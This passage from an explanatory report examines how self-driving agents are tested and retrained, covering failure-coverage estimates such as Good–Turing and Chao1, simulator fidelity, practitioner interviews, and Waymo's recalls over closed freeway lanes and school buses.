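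| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting events for coverage alone was hardly better than selecting them at random, and more than half the events it chose were useless. WM-Cov kept nearly the same coverage, and almost all the events it chose were valid failures. But its score penalizes events that the researchers have already identified as artifacts, so it avoids them largely by design. The result shows how useful reliable validity labels would be, but not how to produce them.

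Cui and colleagues also propose a stopping rule, which ends testing when recent runs have added little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, artifacts are uncommon and no required category is missing. In one demonstration, a simplified version of the rule stopped after 66 runs. A kind of failure that occurs in one run out of 200 would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 66 random runs, so a rule like this can end testing long before it has found the rarer failures.

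### Kinds of failure

To count kinds of failure, a tester has to decide which crashes belong together. Humeniuk and colleagues did this in two stages for their two highway agents. They first compared the cars' relative positions and speeds over the eight steps before each crash and discarded near-duplicates, which left about 200 distinct failures per agent.

They then translated each failure into a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, brakes in the same lane, collision". The difference between two failures is the number of events that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. A program linked each failure to the most similar ones and identified tightly connected groups. The 200 failures formed about 12 groups for each agent.

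The count of 12 patterns depends on the grouping settings. Humeniuk and colleagues tuned these on about 100 examples that they had already sorted into seven groups, and different examples might have led to more or fewer patterns. They watched recordings from the groups and found that most patterns were either unsafe sideways moves or failures to slow down. The same crashes could therefore count as 200 failures, 12 patterns or two broad weaknesses.

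These groups may not match failure regions, because they are based on what happened before a crash, while a failure region is defined by what one repair would remove. An agent that underestimates how fast other cars are approaching might crash both when changing lanes and when following, and a single round of retraining might repair both. Two crashes after a similar cut-in might also have different causes. Engineers could test whether groups share a repair by retraining on one group and checking whether the failures in the others disappear.

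Even a complete list of these patterns would cover only a small part of driving. The simulation had two cars on a two-lane highway, and the researchers focused on four of the 24 critical motorway scenarios in the ISO 34502 standard.

### Estimating what the tests have missed

The Good–Turing estimate predicts not only the failure rate left after perfect repairs but also the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure:

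$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, and $n$ is the number of tests, including those the agent passed.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the formula by treating each test in turn as the last one. That test would reveal a new kind of failure only if no other test had shown the same kind, which is true of exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ tests.

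Suppose a frozen agent fails 60 of 10,000 random tests, and the tester sorts the failures into nine kinds. Five kinds appear 30, 14, 7, 3 and 2 times, and the other four appear once each. The estimated chance that the next test reveals a new kind is 4/10,000, or 0.04%. The overall failure rate is 0.6%, so about one in 15 future failures would be of a new kind.

A related formula, called Chao1, estimates how many kinds exist in total. If the tests have found $S$ kinds, of which $f_2$ appeared exactly twice, then for a large number of tests the estimate is

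$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

In the example, this gives 9 + 16/2 = 17 kinds, so the tests would have found about 53% of them. If a second tester decides that two of the four single failures are the same kind, there are eight kinds, two seen once and two seen twice, and the estimated total is 8 + 4/4 = 9. That one decision raises the estimated failure coverage from 53% to 89%. The Good–Turing estimate is less sensitive, but it still halves to 0.02%.

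Disagreements over labels are common. Cui and colleagues checked the labels of 141 simulated events and found that they agreed exactly for only 41% of the events. The disagreements were mainly about which failures were duplicates.

### Experience from software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimates to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs on an image-processing library without causing a crash. It had found 4,944 paths through the code, 447 of which had been followed by only one input each, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 447 in 63.6 million, or one in 142,000. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been followed by a single input, and the estimated chance had fallen to one in 1.3 million.

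A crash on an untested path would count as something new, so this also gives an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. The estimate is much more stable than one based on the time since the last discovery, which Böhme found could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

The Chao1 formula gave an estimated total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. The fuzzer found 5,392 within a week, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low. By the second estimate, the fuzzer had covered 98% of the paths it could reach, but the true figure was at most about 94%.

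Driving simulations are much slower, so testers usually have thousands of runs rather than millions. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate can be as high as about $0.61/n$. For 10,000 tests, that is a typical error of up to about 0.8 percentage points, or 20 times the estimate in the example. The error is usually far smaller when failures are rare, but a count of four could easily have been two or eight.

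The estimate also assumes that the tests are independent draws from one distribution, that the agent stays the same and that the tester notices every failure. Tests chosen by guided search are not independent. In the crosswalk experiment by Corso and colleagues, for example, the first 25 failures were all alike, so the formula would have given zero, but a later search found two more kinds of failure.

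Böhme's fuzzer also used earlier results to choose new inputs, and the estimates still performed fairly well on six programs. But the estimates covered only the inputs that this fuzzer could generate, just as an estimate from driving tests covers only the scenario distribution used in those tests.

The same method can estimate how much of future driving would involve situations that the tests have not included. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend it to situations with too few examples:

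$$B(\tau) = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N(x) < \tau\}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in real use and $N(x)$ is the number of examples of it in the data. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if there are fewer than $\tau$ examples and zero otherwise. This measure gives common situations more weight than rare ones, unlike a checklist. If testers required at least ten examples of each pattern, the six simulated cut-outs at intersections would count as a gap affecting 8.2% of real scenes.

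Pal and colleagues tested the idea on data from wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not on driving data. When they divided the sensor data finely into situations, about 95% of it fell into situations with fewer than five examples. The share was lower with a coarser division, so the choice of categories matters as much here as it does for parameter coverage.

None of the driving experiments described here reports a Good–Turing estimate for its failures. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, address the closely related question of whether testers have missed any scenario types. They point out that testers could always find a new type, so any claim of complete coverage refers to a particular list of types.

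### Coverage in a test-and-retrain loop

The retraining experiments mainly report failure rates and driving scores, and the published coverage figures come from tests without retraining.

| Study | What the figure counts | Size of the set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and Alexander | Combinations of three distances | 216 | 36% random, 80% guided |
| Arab and colleagues | Combinations of three parameters | Covered by 1,880 simulations | 100% |
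| Cui and colleagues | Weighted categories and pairs | Depends on the labels | 23.6% random, 22.9% WM-Cov |
| Mühlenstädt and Bause | Road users that fit a listed pattern | 18 patterns | 62% |
| Humeniuk and colleagues | Patterns of failure | Unknown | About 12 per agent |

These studies cannot be ranked by their percentages, because the percentages measure different things. The 100% refers to three parameters at one junction, while the 62% describes how well a list fits traffic and does not measure a test campaign.

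The scenarios in Dagdanov et al. have only four parameters, so their coverage can be roughly calculated. In one round, 8,192 uniformly random tests would cover practically all combinations if each parameter had five values, 56% if it had ten and 5% if it had 20. Mei et al. and Hu et al. trained on several hundred recorded street scenes, which do not come from a fixed set of parameter values, so there is no obvious total for calculating coverage.

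If engineers run a retrained agent through the same starting conditions, parameter coverage stays the same, but situation coverage can change because the agent's driving influences what it encounters. For example, an agent that has learned to stop before every junction and stay there will no longer meet situations that arise inside junctions.

Failure coverage has to be measured from scratch after each round of retraining, because adding the new agent's failures to the old counts would mix two different agents and make the Good–Turing estimate meaningless. In the example with nine kinds of failure, each round requires another 10,000 random tests, and someone has to sort the new failures by kind.

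## Evidence from companies and public roads

Companies that operate driverless cars run far more tests than any academic experiment does, and they record failures on real roads. But they publish few of the numbers needed to judge how well a test-and-retrain loop works, such as how many kinds of failure the tests found or how many repairs lasted. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which runs robotaxis in American cities.

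### Waymo's published method

Waymo's December 2025 blog post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three programs. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data, and the Critic looks for poor driving. All three derive from one large model, which engineers adapt to each task. They then train smaller, faster models to imitate the adapted ones.

Waymo improves the Driver in two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator by reinforcement learning. The outer loop starts from real trips without a human driver:

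1. The Critic searches the records of these trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better ways to drive through the same events.
3. The Driver trains on these improved versions.
4. The new Driver is tested in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
5. Waymo releases the new version if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, the Critic examines millions of miles of road driving each week and tens of billions of miles in simulation. Reports from riders and local communities also lead to repairs. In the Simulator, other road users react to the Driver instead of repeating recorded movements.

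The outer loop resembles the test-and-retrain loop, because the cars run a fixed software release between updates. But its failures come from real traffic rather than a random generator, so the trips are close to a sample from the operational distribution, at least for the places and conditions in which Waymo operates. The inner loop is closer to domain randomization, since the Driver learns while it practises. Waymo can change the weather or time of day in a recorded scene with a text prompt, but it does not explain in the posts how it chooses the scenarios. Outsiders would need to know the scenario distribution to turn a count of simulated failures into a failure rate.

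The posts don't give such a count either. They describe the steps and what each program does, but they state without evidence that the Simulator is highly realistic and that the process deals with rare situations. They contain no failure rates before and after retraining, no coverage figures, and no data on how often a repair caused new failures.

The three programs are built from the same model, so they may share its weaknesses. This could make the Critic less effective as a safeguard against a Driver that is, in Waymo's words, "grading its own homework". If the model did not recognize a certain arrangement of cones as a lane closure, the Driver might enter the lane and the Critic might not flag the error. Waymo has other safeguards, including a separate program in the car that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. The public material doesn't show how often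 the Critic misses a failure.

Waymo considers road driving too slow a way to find every rare event, but it does not claim that simulation is enough. It argues that driverless trips reveal situations that a simulation might miss. For major changes, including safety-relevant software updates, it applies twelve acceptance criteria. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready.

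### What testers at nine companies report

Interviews with testers elsewhere support that view. *In the Driver's Seat*, published in July 2026, reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries, all in Europe or Asia. It identifies 13 challenges in four groups.

| Group | Challenges | Responses that participants described |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Incomplete coverage, unrealistic generated scenarios, databases with too little variety | Adding road data and generated scenarios |
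| Fidelity | Differences between simulation and reality, conditions that affect sensors, changes in behaviour when a model moves to the car's computer | Better simulators, retesting after the move |
| Running tests | Unstable systems, failures that testers cannot reproduce, missing or inaccessible logs, too little time and equipment | Remote access to logs, but no general solution for failures that testers cannot reproduce |
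| Release decisions | Unclear acceptance criteria, weak safety arguments for learned systems, no comparable public benchmarks | Calls for common benchmarks, but no generally effective solution for the other two |

Participants had no established way to judge coverage or whether scenarios are realistic enough. To decide when to stop testing, they combined requirements, collision counts, coverage figures and mileage targets with their own experience. Two said that limited time and equipment restrict how much they can test, so teams sometimes accept known limitations.

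Failures that testers cannot reproduce are a particular problem for a test-and-retrain loop, because engineers need to rerun a failure to check that they have fixed it. If a stored scenario makes the agent fail only once in 50 runs, engineers would need about 150 reruns without a failure to rule out the original failure rate with 95% confidence.

Nine interviews cannot show how common these problems are. The researchers recruited seven of the nine participants through existing contacts, and relied on participants' accounts without inspecting test records. But the participants had little obvious reason to exaggerate the gaps in their own methods, and they worked for very different companies, from a firm with fewer than ten employees to several large carmakers.

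### From the simulator to the road

The interviewees thought a simulator's adequacy depended on what it was used to test. One that is adequate for testing how an agent plans its path may be useless for testing how it reacts to shadows or reflections, because those are hard to reproduce. The agent in the car also may not behave exactly like the one that passed the tests. One engineer described models that behaved differently after colleagues had compressed them to fit the car's computer. The same could be true of Waymo's smaller versions of its models.

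A tester can check whether a simulated failure rate applies to the road by comparing it with the failure rate measured there. In a worked example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator fails their fidelity criterion.

These figures do not prove that the simulator is wrong. If $\hat p_r$ and $\hat p_s$ are the observed rates on the road and in simulation, and $n_r$ and $n_s$ the numbers of scenarios, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

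$$\hat p_r - \hat p_s \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_r(1-\hat p_r)}{n_r}+\frac{\hat p_s(1-\hat p_s)}{n_s}}$$

This gives 1.15 percentage points, plus or minus 1.7. The two rates could be equal, but near misses could also be more than twice as common on the road as in the simulator. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference between the rates, but with so little data, that result wouldn't be evidence that the simulator is accurate.

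More simulation would barely reduce the margin of error, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. Even with unlimited simulated runs, the margin would still be 1.6 points. Reducing it to half a point would take about 5,000 road scenarios. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 scenarios, estimating its rate on the road to within 50% would take about 150,000 road scenarios. Testers therefore compare near misses instead, although a simulator that reproduces near misses well may still not reproduce crashes accurately.

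Matching failure rates on the road and in the simulator are also not enough for retraining. Suppose the agent has near misses in 3% of scenarios in both, but they happen in low sun on the road and at merges in the simulator. Retraining on the simulator's failures would target merging and leave the problem with low sun. To detect this, a tester has to recreate individual road scenarios in the simulator and check whether the agent does the same thing in both.

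Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, uses paired tests of this kind. It reported in 2025 that its simulator had a realism score of 99.7%. The score measures how closely the truck's driving in a digital copy of a real test matches its driving in the test itself. It does not mean that the simulator predicts 99.7% of failures, because two almost identical paths can end differently if the truck passes another vehicle with only a few centimetres to spare. Each comparison also requires a real drive, so it is hard to include the crashes that engineers most want to predict.

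Such a score may not apply to the next version of the agent either. If retraining teaches the agent to brake much harder on wet roads, its safety in the simulator will depend on how well the simulator models tyre grip under hard braking. Comparisons with the earlier agent, which braked gently, would not have tested that.

### Repeated entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recalls show what happened after some of its repairs reached the road. The best-documented case began in Phoenix in April 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six occasions when Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures.

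On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the work zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars in June.

The June remedy included new software that improved the recognition of work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in work zones. Waymo changed its operations too, to better identify planned closures in advance and to let staff give more remote help to a car that had entered one.

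*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November, three days before the last three entries, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
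|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into work zones in Phoenix, followed by operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven entries in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs the recall software and resumes freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
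| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of the whole fleet, with no final remedy |

The cars involved in November almost certainly had the June remedy or later software, because Waymo told the regulator that every car capable of driverless operation had received the remedy by 29 June and that new cars get the latest release. This inference from the dates is less direct for Waymo's newer sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not cover. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's regulator imposed the ban because cars kept entering active work zones despite earlier corrective actions.

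The counts don't show whether the June remedy reduced the problem. There were at least 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the first period and had a larger fleet in the second. The reports also don't give the number of closures the cars passed correctly, so the failure rate can't be calculated. The lack of reported entries between late June and October could mean that the remedy worked for a time, or that the November recall counted only from 1 October.

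The entries were not independent either. Five were from one day in Phoenix and seven from one day in the Bay Area. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes three cars that entered the same kind of closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure until someone intervenes, so the 24 entries may represent far fewer distinct situations. This repetition makes the fault easier to notice but gives engineers less varied examples to use in fixing it.

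There are at least two possible explanations for the problem's return. The June remedy may have repaired only part of a failure region, such as closures with the same layout as those in May. Or the new entries may belong to another failure region that looks similar from outside. A car that fails to recognize cones and one that recognizes them but swerves to avoid something else both end up in the closed lane, but they need different repairs.

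The public records may not show whether either software update involved retraining. The June filing leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank, and it describes what the new software does but not how engineers produced it. They could have retrained a network, changed a rule, or done both, so the case is not a direct test of retraining. It does show that a company with a very large simulator and fleet released several fixes for a known problem without eliminating it.

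As a temporary fix, Waymo stopped driving on freeways in November. This prevents the failures by keeping the cars away from the dangerous scenarios, but it does not repair the driving agent, so the cars can still have the same fault when freeway service resumes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

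The second recall Waymo filed that day concerned a much more specific situation. A car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction and was in a collision. Waymo had completed an update for this on 6 November. A random generator would produce this scenario only if someone had included traffic officers, hand signals and obstacles that hide the officer partway through.

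### A fault that came with an update

In an earlier recall, a software update had triggered the fault. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. As Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature caused no known problem with stopped school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, but the software classified them as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and they drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

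A change to one part of the system altered behaviour in a situation it was not meant to affect. Experiments on forgetting measure this kind of new failure, although the filing doesn't mention retraining here either. A regression test with a school bus might have caught the fault, but only if the test kept running after the car stopped.

Waymo first recorded the behaviour on 22 September 2025 and identified the cause in October. It installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

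In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) notes that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. This is not clear evidence that the fix failed, because the period after the update was much longer, about a year compared with two months. If incidents had continued at only a third of the earlier rate, most would still have come after the fix.

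*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The original 12 citations came within about seven weeks, a rate that would have produced nearly 90 in a year. The number of violations therefore probably fell, but the comparison is rough because school districts and police count different things. The later incidents show that the fix did not remove every such failure, at least not immediately. They may also have had other causes, since a car can pass a school bus without its software first classifying the bus as blocking the way.

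### A good overall record

Waymo's crash record is much better than these recalls might suggest. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. The result depends on how well Waymo matched the human drivers to the roads its cars use, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference over so many miles.

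Cars can have this record and still have a persistent fault, because the overall rate combines every situation they meet. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. If the cars then had four more in closed freeway lanes, the reduction would fall from 82% to 81.6%, which still rounds to 82%, even though they might be far more dangerous than human drivers in those lanes.

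The autumn entries would not have affected the figure, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them and its analysis ended in June. A count of injury crashes leaves out cases where a car drives past construction workers without hitting anyone. California's regulator judged the risk by where the cars had gone and who was working there, not by the number of people hurt.

The record is also weak evidence about any one method of testing or retraining. It reflects the whole service, including the sensors, the detailed maps, the program that checks each planned path, the help from remote staff, and Waymo's choice of where and when to drive. The cars' safety could come mainly from simulated practice, from fixes based on real trips, or from something else. To separate these effects, Waymo would have to compare versions of the Driver that differed only in how it trained them.

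The 270 million miles also cover many versions of the software, and a good record with one version does not guarantee a good record with the next. Waymo could not have found the school-bus fault in the miles its cars drove before August 2025, because the fault first appeared in that month's release.
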